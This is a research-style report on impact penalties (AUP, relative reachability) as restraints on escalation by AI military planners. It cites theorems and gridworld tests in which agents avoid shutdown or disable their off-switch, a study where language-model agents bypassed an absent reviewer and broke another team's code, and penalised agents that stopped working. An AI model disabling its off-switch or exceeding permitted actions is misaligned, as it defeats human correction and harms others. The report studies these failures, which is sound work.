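# Impact penalties, wartime proportionality and rules of engagement as limits on escalation by AI planners

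## Escalation, option-seeking and the restraints compared

Military staffs compare courses of action by considering what to strike, where to move and how the enemy will probably reply. Software now does part of this work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command applications, built by defence contractors, that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. In this report, a planner is any AI system that proposes or chooses military courses of action. A planner looks for actions that score well against a goal, and in a war, fighting harder or more widely can improve the score.

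AI alignment research and military rules both bear on how to restrain an AI planner. Researchers in alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have designed penalties for actions that change the world too much. Armed forces already follow legal rules on proportionate force and standing orders about when to shoot. Comparing these restraints requires some vocabulary from strategy and a little mathematics.

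### Escalation, the ladder and escalation dominance

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a study by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008) at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. In vertical escalation, the fighting grows more intense through new weapons or new kinds of target, as when Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War. In horizontal escalation, the fighting spreads to new places or draws in new participants. Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991 hoping to draw it into the war. A government can also escalate by expanding its war aims, even without changing how or where it fights.

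Because the definition says "at least one side", an act can count as escalation even if only the enemy sees it that way. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, alliance planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that war before, took the strike as a major escalation. Morgan and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a threshold that only the enemy sees. A planner therefore cannot work out how escalatory a strike is from the physical damage alone.

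The best-known model of escalation is the ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. Its 44 rungs run from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal (The Harvard Crimson, 1965). More than half the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. The United States climbed some of the lower rungs in Vietnam, where it went from bombing the North to mining Haiphong harbour and then to sending B-52 bombers against Hanoi. Kahn offered the ladder as a list of options and wrote that no path up it was inevitable (reprinted in a Hudson Institute collection of his remarks). In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) adapted it into 30 options for language models playing national leaders.

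The ladder model assumes that both sides see the same rungs in the same order, which the Tomahawk episode contradicts. It also makes escalation look as if it always takes effort, because, as Morgan and colleagues put it, "you cannot fall up a ladder". They prefer to compare escalation to crossing a steep mountainside with the worst war at the bottom. A few steps down may help the traveller along, but a slip is always possible.

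Escalation dominance is the ability to fight at a higher level of conflict on better terms than the enemy can. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, credits the term to Kahn. NATO came close to it against Serbia in 1999, when the Serbs saw that their air defences, NATO's bombing errors and the prospect of outside help had not weakened the alliance's resolve. Cases as clear as this are rare, because even a much weaker enemy can usually turn to irregular warfare or use its own civilians as shields. Strategists also disagree about whether dominance deters or provokes an enemy.

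Kahn (1970) argues in *The Concept of Escalation* that escalation is tempting because either side in a limited conflict could usually win by raising its effort, provided the other side did not match the increase. The extra effort would often be small compared with the value of victory. In his view, each side holds back mainly because it fears that the other will react or overreact, and much less because of the burden of escalation itself. If that is right, a planner that forecasts enemy reactions badly, or ignores them, lacks the main reason not to escalate. A restraint then has to add a penalty for escalation that the planner's own calculations omit.

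### How researchers model a goal-directed agent

The alignment literature mostly uses the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the forces are, how much fuel they have and which radars work. In each state the agent picks an *action*, which leads to a new state, either with certainty or with known probabilities. A *reward* function assigns a number to each state to encode the goal. A *policy* is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each state.

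The model weights future rewards using a *discount rate*, γ, between 0 and 1. It multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 after two steps, and an endless stream of 1s, starting today, adds up to 10. A γ closer to 1 gives more weight to rewards in the distant future.

The *value* of a state is the best total the agent can expect from there, if it follows the best policy for its goal:

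V(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

Two situations can give a planner the same reward today but differ in value, which is the reward it can expect over time. Suppose a planner earns 1 for every day that friendly troops hold a bridge. Today's reward is the same whether or not enemy guns can reach the bridge, but the value is lower if they can, because the troops may no longer hold it next week. A planner that maximises value will therefore act against the guns, even though they are not part of its goal.

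### Why most goals favour open options

Option-seeking means choosing actions because they widen what one can do later, whatever the final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying alive and gathering resources. The arguments for it were informal for a long time, until Alexander Turner and colleagues turned it into theorems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) sets these out in full.

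Turner defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average value it offers across many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer control. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end, where the agent stays for ever, has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three places, the power is 3/4. More choice raises the average because the agent can pick whichever outcome has the highest reward under its goal.

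An average depends on which goals are included, so Turner also proves a result based on counting. Suppose one box holds a diamond card and another holds a heart and a spade. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three cards in six ways, and an agent that takes the most valuable card chooses the two-card box in four of them. The theorem uses "most goals" in a similar sense. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the other.

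The result holds only under conditions, and they are demanding.

- The futures open after one action must contain a *copy* of the futures open after the other. Swapping the labels of some states has to turn every future on the poorer side into one on the richer side. A longer list of futures is not enough if they differ in shape.
- The choice must be a real fork. For the claim about which action is best, the agent must be able to reach the states on either side only by taking the matching action at the fork. For the claim about power, it must be unable to return to the fork after taking the poorer action.
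- The numbers of states and actions are finite, the agent sees the state completely, and it acts optimally.

For a strict majority of goals, the richer side must also hold at least one extra future that is best for some goal. A companion theorem covers agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. It compares the sets of situations in which an agent can settle, and requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller and that neither overlap with the remaining possibilities. Its best-known consequence is that the best long-run policy avoids shutdown for most reward functions, because being switched off is a single state with no exit. Turner illustrates this with Pac-Man, where most reward functions over the game's states favour staying clear of the ghosts, whether or not those functions resemble the real score.

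These results do not predict how a trained system will behave. The share of shuffled goals that favor an option is not the probability that a particular planner has one of those goals, because designers do not pick goals by shuffling. Turner concedes this, and adds that real tasks hide much of the state from the agent and that learned policies are rarely optimal. In war the hidden part is large. A later chapter of the thesis relaxes the assumption of optimality. It covers any "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one whose choice can be moved from the poorer option to the richer by changing its goal setting, and shows that the more ways there are to move it, the larger the majority of settings that favor the richer option. With the cards there are two ways, and the majority is two to one. This result still describes most settings of a procedure, which may not include the one a developer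 ships.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two, because an agent may care about other things as well. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but Thorstad still would not rob a bank. The point is sound, and it counts against reading the theorem as a prediction of catastrophe. It is less reassuring about a wartime planner, where the troubling behaviour is an extra wave of strikes or a base moved forward. An agent could do either while seeking far less power than it would need to subdue humanity, and force is already permitted in war.

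Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much. In many situations, no sensible measure of power ranks the options. For example, blowing up a bridge blocks both the enemy's advance and one's own, and whether that leaves a force with more or fewer options depends on what it plans to do next. Tarsney expects the idea to predict better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, a chance that few battlefield decisions offer.

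### Escalation as option-seeking

Some escalatory acts do fit the pattern. Air superiority, enough control of the sky to fly without serious interference, makes it easier to bomb, photograph, drop supplies and evacuate the wounded. Commanders would want it whether their orders were to take a town or to protect a relief convoy. Moving aircraft to a forward base brings more targets within range, whatever they are. Disabling the enemy's command posts limits how the enemy can respond, which leaves more of one's own plans workable. A planner could choose any of these acts early in a campaign, for almost any final goal.

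The comparison works less well when the enemy can adapt. Turner's model has one agent in an environment that follows fixed rules. It can represent an opponent whose habits are known, by including those habits in the probabilities, but not one who changes them after seeing what the planner is doing. Turner says there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking disempowers others in the environment. Strategists have long studied how enemies react. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that if NATO suppressed Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war, Moscow might fear a disarming nuclear strike and use its own nuclear weapons first. *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND study (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), also includes a threat to command and control among its 15 risk factors. The actions that appear to give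 a planner the most options can be the ones most likely to provoke a response that removes those options.

That reply also casts doubt on the theorem's first condition. Escalation counts as the choice with more options only if the futures after it include a copy of those available without it, and often they do not. Mazarr and colleagues observe that once a belligerent has broken a limit, it is hard to restore short of ending the war. Escalating may therefore remove the option of fighting a limited war. In 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean invaders out of the South and then pushed into North Korea, which seemed to open the way to a united peninsula. China entered the war, and two more years of attrition followed. A planner that counted only its own next moves would have scored the advance as a gain in options.

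Other escalation has little to do with gaining options. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to cripple the British war economy, which was its direct aim rather than preparation for a later choice. The campaign failed and brought the United States into the war sooner than Germany had expected. As a general rule, according to Mazarr and colleagues, a state that can improve its prospects by escalating has reason to do so unless it already expects to win or the added harm to itself outweighs the benefit. A planner told to win would follow the same reasoning even if it did not seek power. A restraint aimed only at option-seeking could therefore work perfectly and still allow escalation like Germany's.

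### The restraints

"Restraint" here means any rule or penalty meant to hold a planner back. The impact penalty, which comes from alignment research, reduces a planner's reward according to how much its action changes the situation. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner introduced, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making situations unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable.

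The law has two largely different rules called proportionality. Attack proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated concrete and direct military advantage. Self-defence proportionality limits force used in self-defence to what the defence requires. Rules of engagement are orders that say when, where, against whom and with what weapons a force may fight, and who must approve. They may include a casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack needs higher-level approval.

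An order never to fire would prevent most escalation, but no commander at war could accept it. The same act, such as destroying a radar, can be routine one night and on another persuade an enemy that its nuclear forces are the next target. A restraint that treats both strikes the same will either allow the dangerous one or forbid the routine one. Can any of these restraints discourage escalation without making ordinary fighting impossible?

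## How impact penalties are calculated

Impact penalties address a practical difficulty: designers can usually say what an agent should achieve, but they cannot list everything it should leave alone. A very capable system with the job of filtering spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed penalising large changes of every kind, so that nobody would have to write the list. In their general form, the system maximises

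U = u − μR.

The function u scores how well the system achieves its goal, R measures the impact, and μ is the penalty weight, which later authors write as λ or β. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u but not R, so that the system can't accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous success.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed measuring R against a baseline world in which the system was never switched on. To make such a world a real possibility, the start signal would pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The system would then have to keep a huge number of unrelated facts, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, about as likely as they would have been without it. They hoped that no system could gain great power without changing some of these probabilities. They also suggested taking many different goals and checking that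 switching the system on made little expected difference to any of them. They tested neither idea, but working programs later used AUP, which resembles the second.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step t, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

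Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The action leads to state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same time step. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the penalty weight. Every impact penalty requires choosing a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight, and most known failures come from choosing one of them badly.

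Krakovna and colleagues subtract impact from the reward rather than forbidding it, and use two household tasks to explain why. An agent that has to cross a room quickly should walk around a vase, because the detour adds little time. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. A ban on irreversible acts would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette. A penalty of the right size prevents only the damage that the task does not justify. A military planner needs the same latitude because almost every strike is irreversible.

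### Attainable utility preservation

AUP measures change by how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply these auxiliary goals alongside the real one. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the value the agent could expect under auxiliary goal number i if it took action a in state s and then followed the best policy for that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. With n auxiliary goals, the penalty is

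Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|.

The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a rise and a fall of the same size count equally. The size of the Q values is arbitrary, because doubling all the rewards of a goal doubles its values without changing what the agent should do. AUP corrects for this by dividing by everything the agent could attain after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅).

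The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the real goal and λ, the penalty weight, is zero or more. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears.

In an invented example, a planner is considering whether to move a squadron forward. Its three auxiliary goals are guarding a port in the rear, supplying a garrison and photographing the enemy coast. If it does nothing, it could attain 10, 8 and 2 on these goals. After the move, it could attain 7, 8 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the move reduces the reward by 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2. The planner should move the squadron only if doing so earns more than 0.2 units of reward on its main goal.

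The auxiliary goals do not have to include the goal the designers should have set. According to Turner and colleagues, the ability to do one thing tends to go together with the ability to do others. For instance, damage to expensive factory equipment sets back every goal that uses the equipment. An agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the right one, which it will need once the designers notice and correct their mistake.

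### Relative reachability

Relative reachability does without auxiliary goals and considers which situations the agent could still bring about. Krakovna and colleagues first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

reach(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᵣ^N.

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount rate, at most 1, that makes distant states count as less reachable. A state one step away has a reachability of γᵣ, and a state that no policy can reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is 1, distance has no effect and the formula gives the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

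The penalty compares the current state s with the baseline s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states x, of max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0).

S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states, so the result is an average. The "max" replaces any negative difference with zero. Suppose there are only four states, A to D, and γᵣ is 1. The agent could reach A, B and C from the baseline, and it can reach B, C and D from its current state. Losing A contributes 1 and gaining D contributes nothing, so the penalty is 1/4. If the agent had gained D without losing A, the penalty would have been zero.

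### Why it matters whether gains count

Relative reachability therefore penalises only losses, while AUP penalises gains as well. Turner and colleagues use the case of shutdown to defend penalising gains, though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it hides. Hiding would leave it more able to pursue almost any goal than being switched off would. If only losses are penalised, the agent can hide without penalty, and the operators lose their chance to correct it. Because AUP also counts gains, it gives hiding a large penalty.

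This difference also matters for option-seeking. If an action raises the total that an agent could attain across its auxiliary goals, the AUP penalty is at least as large as the rise, because a sum of absolute changes can never be smaller than the change in the sum. Under relative reachability, an agent can often make such gains without a penalty. For example, suppose a planner moves aircraft to a forward base and could still bring them home. Ignoring fuel, and with γᵣ at 1, it incurs no penalty because it has not lost access to anything, however many new targets are now within range. A penalty meant to limit escalation through option-seeking has to count gains, so AUP is the better design on this point.

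AUP still penalizes some changes that leave a planner's overall power the same. In the squadron example, the attainable total is 20 both before and after the move, so the average ability is unchanged, but AUP penalizes the planner because its abilities have shifted from one goal to another. Counting gains also increases the penalty on useful work. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can hinder an agent in bringing about desirable change more than a penalty on losses would. For example, an AUP planner would incur a penalty for clearing mines from a road, because that helps with almost any later goal.

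### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines in *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. They scored it on a scale where 1 means the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 means the unsafe behaviour the board was designed to elicit.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the situation when the agent began. In the sushi experiment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP scored 0, because they removed the sushi. Once the person eats the dish, the starting state cannot be restored,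 and the agent is penalized for a change the person caused. This fault, in which an agent stops other people's actions or natural processes to keep its penalty down, is called *interference*.

The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, removes that incentive because the diner eats the sushi in the baseline too. The vase experiment shows a weakness in this baseline. A vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The version with γᵣ at 1 avoided it because lifting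 the vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty under that version.

The third choice, the stepwise inaction baseline, comes from Turner and colleagues. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its latest action with doing nothing. The agent is penalized once for each action, at the same time as it receives the reward for that action. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline performed well in both the sushi and the vase experiments.

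The box experiment revealed a fault that changing the baseline cannot fix. The agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. An older measure, plain unreachability, measures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Both routes make an exact return impossible, because even if the agent moves the box back, the agent ends up on the wrong side of it. Both therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short one. This fault is called *insensitivity to magnitude*, because breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Agents with plain unreachability scored 0 under all three baselines, while those with relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1. An AI planner using plain unreachability would incur the same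 penalty for sinking one patrol boat as for sinking a fleet.

These scores show each penalty at its best because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for every penalty on every board and kept the one that performed best by a standard hidden from the agent. Someone using a planner in a new war would have no such standard for choosing the weight.

### Delayed effects and rollouts

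The stepwise baseline also has a weakness. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the penalty is small. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also has it on the belt and breaking, so the penalty never counts the breakage.

Turner and colleagues work through the same problem with an off-switch. The single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount rate γ of 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. The agent can disable the switch now or at the next step, and if it does neither, the switch shuts it down. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth only 1 less, because the best policy for the auxiliary goal would disable the switch at the next step. The difference should be about 250.

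The remedy is a rollout, in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares the two results. The agent is still on in one simulated future and off in the other, so the penalty becomes large. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues combine the comparisons at all later steps, with less weight on the more distant ones, which also catches harm that arrives after the cut-off. Both methods need a model that predicts the future well, and the programmer can supply a perfect one for a case as simple as a vase on a belt.

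Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, also object that a rollout assumes the agent stops acting after its first move. It therefore misjudges plans that take several moves, such as jumping and then landing safely. They also argue that some offsetting is desirable, using an example from later work by Krakovna. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will eventually knock over a vase. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards does not reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. Similarly, a planner penalised for moving missile launchers forward would not have that penalty reduced if it withdrew them. Under AUP it would be penalised again, since the withdrawal also changes what it could do.

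### The gridworld tests of AUP

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five boards, some designed by them and some by others. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. On four boards, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and each board had a different side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling the agent's off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The fifth board repeated the example of the vase on the belt. A side effect took 2 points off a score that was hidden from the agent.

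By default, λ was 0.67, γ was 0.996, and the agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. One version learned by trial and error and compared only the next step. Another used a perfect model to plan nine steps ahead, with rollouts. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time in the planning version.

| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
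|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, planning with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, learning without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
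| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Only the full planning version passed all five tests. The learning version failed the off-switch test because, as explained above, disabling the switch incurs almost no penalty without a rollout. Relative reachability failed two tests, but Turner and colleagues attributed this to its baseline and to the fact that it ignores gains. They expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's choices on both.

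Krakovna and colleagues also tested agents on the off-switch board, and their results match those of Turner and colleagues on gains and losses. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, whether the penalty used relative reachability or AUP's measure. Agents penalized for both gains and losses left it alone. The two groups' results differ for the starting-state baseline, under which every agent Krakovna and colleagues tested left the switch alone, but the one Turner and colleagues tested disabled it. The finding about losses also depends on how being switched off is modeled, since it did not hold on another board, where interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

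The number of auxiliary goals mattered surprisingly little, and five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect on the crate board. If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, a designer would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that protected the crate. The result supports the claim that the abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, at least on a board with a few dozen states.

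When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, so their ratio is 1 and the reward for success is 1 − λ. That reward is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but it is negative when λ is above 1, and the agent does better by staying away from the goal. The limit is 1 only because the goal was worth 1 point. If the goal had been worth 10, the limit would have been 10, so a designer can't infer the right weight for one task from a weight that worked on another. When λ was too small, the penalty didn't prevent side effects, so the designer also has to find a value between the two extremes.

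### Larger tests in SafeLife

Exact relative reachability does not scale far beyond tiny gridworlds, because it compares every state with every other. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing cells of certain colours, but it can destroy fragile green patterns in its way just by passing near them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

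"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" simplified the penalty by dropping the scale and averaging the absolute changes over the auxiliary goals. It used only one auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that compressed images of the game into a single number. During training, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Without the scale, these weights can't be compared with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds.

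Turner and colleagues compared the AUP agent with one that learned by the same algorithm without a penalty. In the easiest building task, the AUP agent caused 27.8% of the other agent's side effects and earned slightly more reward. With more green patterns on the board, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. When random new cells kept appearing, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. When the task was to remove red cells, it earned a similar reward but avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty sometimes helped the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher rewards, but they could not confirm this.

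A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from the starting state, protected the green patterns better than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing else moved. But agents trained with it earned less reward in those tasks, and usually none when new cells kept appearing. AUP has the advantage of being lenient towards changes the agent can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and k = 5, that limit is 4.7, compared with a maximum of 33 for an irreversible change.

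Some of the results remain unexplained. Extra auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one. When λ rose to 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tested the agents mostly on the levels used for training. In war, an agent's actions normally have distant effects, and the agent normally sees only part of its surroundings. Turner and colleagues warn that distant effects may never show up in an agent's own auxiliary values, and that nobody had yet tried AUP where the agent's view is partial.

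### Problems the early work left open

Lindner and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found open problems in all three parts of the penalty. Inaction baselines rely on doing nothing being safe, but an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash, and combat is an even harder case. The measures of change also do not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It will choose the process with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and a slightly larger amount from another process would be harmless. Designers can build such distinctions into the auxiliary goals, but then they have to specify by hand what matters, which the method was meant to avoid.

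The third problem Lindner and colleagues raise concerns chaotic environments, where small acts have large and unpredictable consequences. Almost every action then leads to a very different outcome from doing nothing. A high penalty weight stops the agent from acting at all, and a weight low enough to let it act may no longer prevent serious damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them. Lindner and colleagues are less worried when only unusual actions, such as firing onboard weapons, have such effects, since an agent can do without those. But firing weapons is a normal action for a military planner, so the penalty would discourage it from doing its job.

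Armstrong and Levinstein had already pointed out that several systems could each keep their own impact low and still have a large impact together. They suggested making each system indifferent to what the others do, but said this was a patch for one problem and that they could not prove there were no others.

### Tests on language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

Gridworld and SafeLife agents learned a single game from scratch. Most agents now in use are language models that write code, call software tools and send messages. Nobody can calculate their optimal values for a set of auxiliary goals, so recent work has kept some parts of the older method and replaced others.

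*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, comparing the imagined result of each action with the result of doing nothing. Its penalty covers only negative effects, so it lacks the protection AUP gets from also penalizing improvements in the agent's own position. Checks for reversibility have moved into the software around the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard named POLAR that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. It also describes a widely used protocol that lets software suppliers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though the protocol treats these marks as hints that an agent can ignore.

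In an October 2026 experiment, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) quantified side effects among cooperating agents. Two language-model agents had separate programming tasks in a shared codebase, and one needed a change to a file that the other owned. The rules sent such requests to a reviewer, who was unavailable, but the file's owner often made the change anyway to help. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious version of the change broke software belonging to an absent third team, although a harmless version always existed.

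In one condition, Choudhury and colleagues told the agents that everyone would lose 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed, the same amount an agent earned for passing a test of its own. They also showed the agents a running record of penalties. Over 200 trap tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, the number of favours fell from 155 to 141, and the number that did harm fell from about 68 (43.9% of favours) to about 34 (24.1%). Some agents switched to a safer version of the change, for example by adding a separate setting for the colleague and leaving the shared one alone. Others stopped helping, in at least one case where the original favour had been harmless.

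This is encouraging evidence that a penalty can leave an agent useful, but it is weak evidence for AUP. The penalty applied to one specific harm that automatic tests could detect, and it used neither auxiliary goals nor a do-nothing baseline. Reporting the damage also did as much as penalising it. When Choudhury and colleagues dropped the penalty and only reported which of the absent team's tests had failed and which edits were responsible, the harmful share fell to 20.7%, and favours rose to 87% of tasks. In a separate set of tasks, telling agents to make only the changes their own task required ended favours completely, and the agents that needed help then finished none of their tasks.

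The old problem of agents that stop acting recurred in *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with a penalty for breaking rules that a program can check. When the penalty was the only training signal, task success fell to zero in every run because the agents settled on behaviour that broke no rules but achieved nothing. *RLVP* remedied this by keeping the reward for success as the main signal and combining the penalty with credit for following the rules and with examples of good behaviour.

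Overman and Bayati (2026) propose the closest recent relative of AUP in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They fault AUP for requiring the optimal values for every auxiliary goal, offering no principled way to choose λ, and giving no guarantee about how often the agent will misbehave. In their version, a panel of smaller language models scores each action the main agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far each model's score differs from its score for a cautious baseline action, just as AUP adds up differences in attainable value. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, which steers the violation rate towards a target the designer picks in advance.

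Overman and Bayati tested the penalty on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which human annotators have marked acts such as harm, theft and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the scores. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5% without the penalty and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49.0, a drop well within the spread between runs. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell by more than a quarter to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 that an agent earned by always taking the safest option.

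The game had no option of doing nothing, so the baseline was the available action that broke the fewest ethical rules. The weight could adjust only because a model reported each violation after it happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings such reports arrive late or rarely. They also say that the method controls a long-run average and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. A planner with a target violation rate of 1% would meet it even if it started a nuclear war in one of 100 decisions, provided it committed no violations in the other 99.

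## Impact penalties when there is an enemy

The gridworlds and SafeLife had no enemy trying to defeat the agent. The conveyor belts kept moving and the human kept pacing whatever the agent did. An enemy watches a planner's moves and responds to them, which complicates the baseline, the size of the penalty and the choice of whose abilities to measure. The papers on impact penalties do not analyze a war, so the derivations below are inferences from their formulas, not published results.

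### Doing nothing under attack

Krakovna and colleagues give a civilian example of how a dangerous baseline can let an agent cause harm without penalty. If a self-driving car on a winding road takes a bend too fast and spills a passenger's coffee, it incurs no penalty, because doing nothing would have led to a crash that also spilled the coffee.

A force under attack is in a similar position. Suppose enemy bombers will destroy a waterworks unless the garrison shoots them down. In a rollout of the do-nothing baseline, the waterworks is destroyed, and situations in which it still stands can no longer be reached. Relative reachability penalizes the planner only for making situations less reachable than they are in that baseline. The planner could therefore shell the waterworks to keep enemy infantry out and incur no penalty for the loss, even if it could have saved the building.

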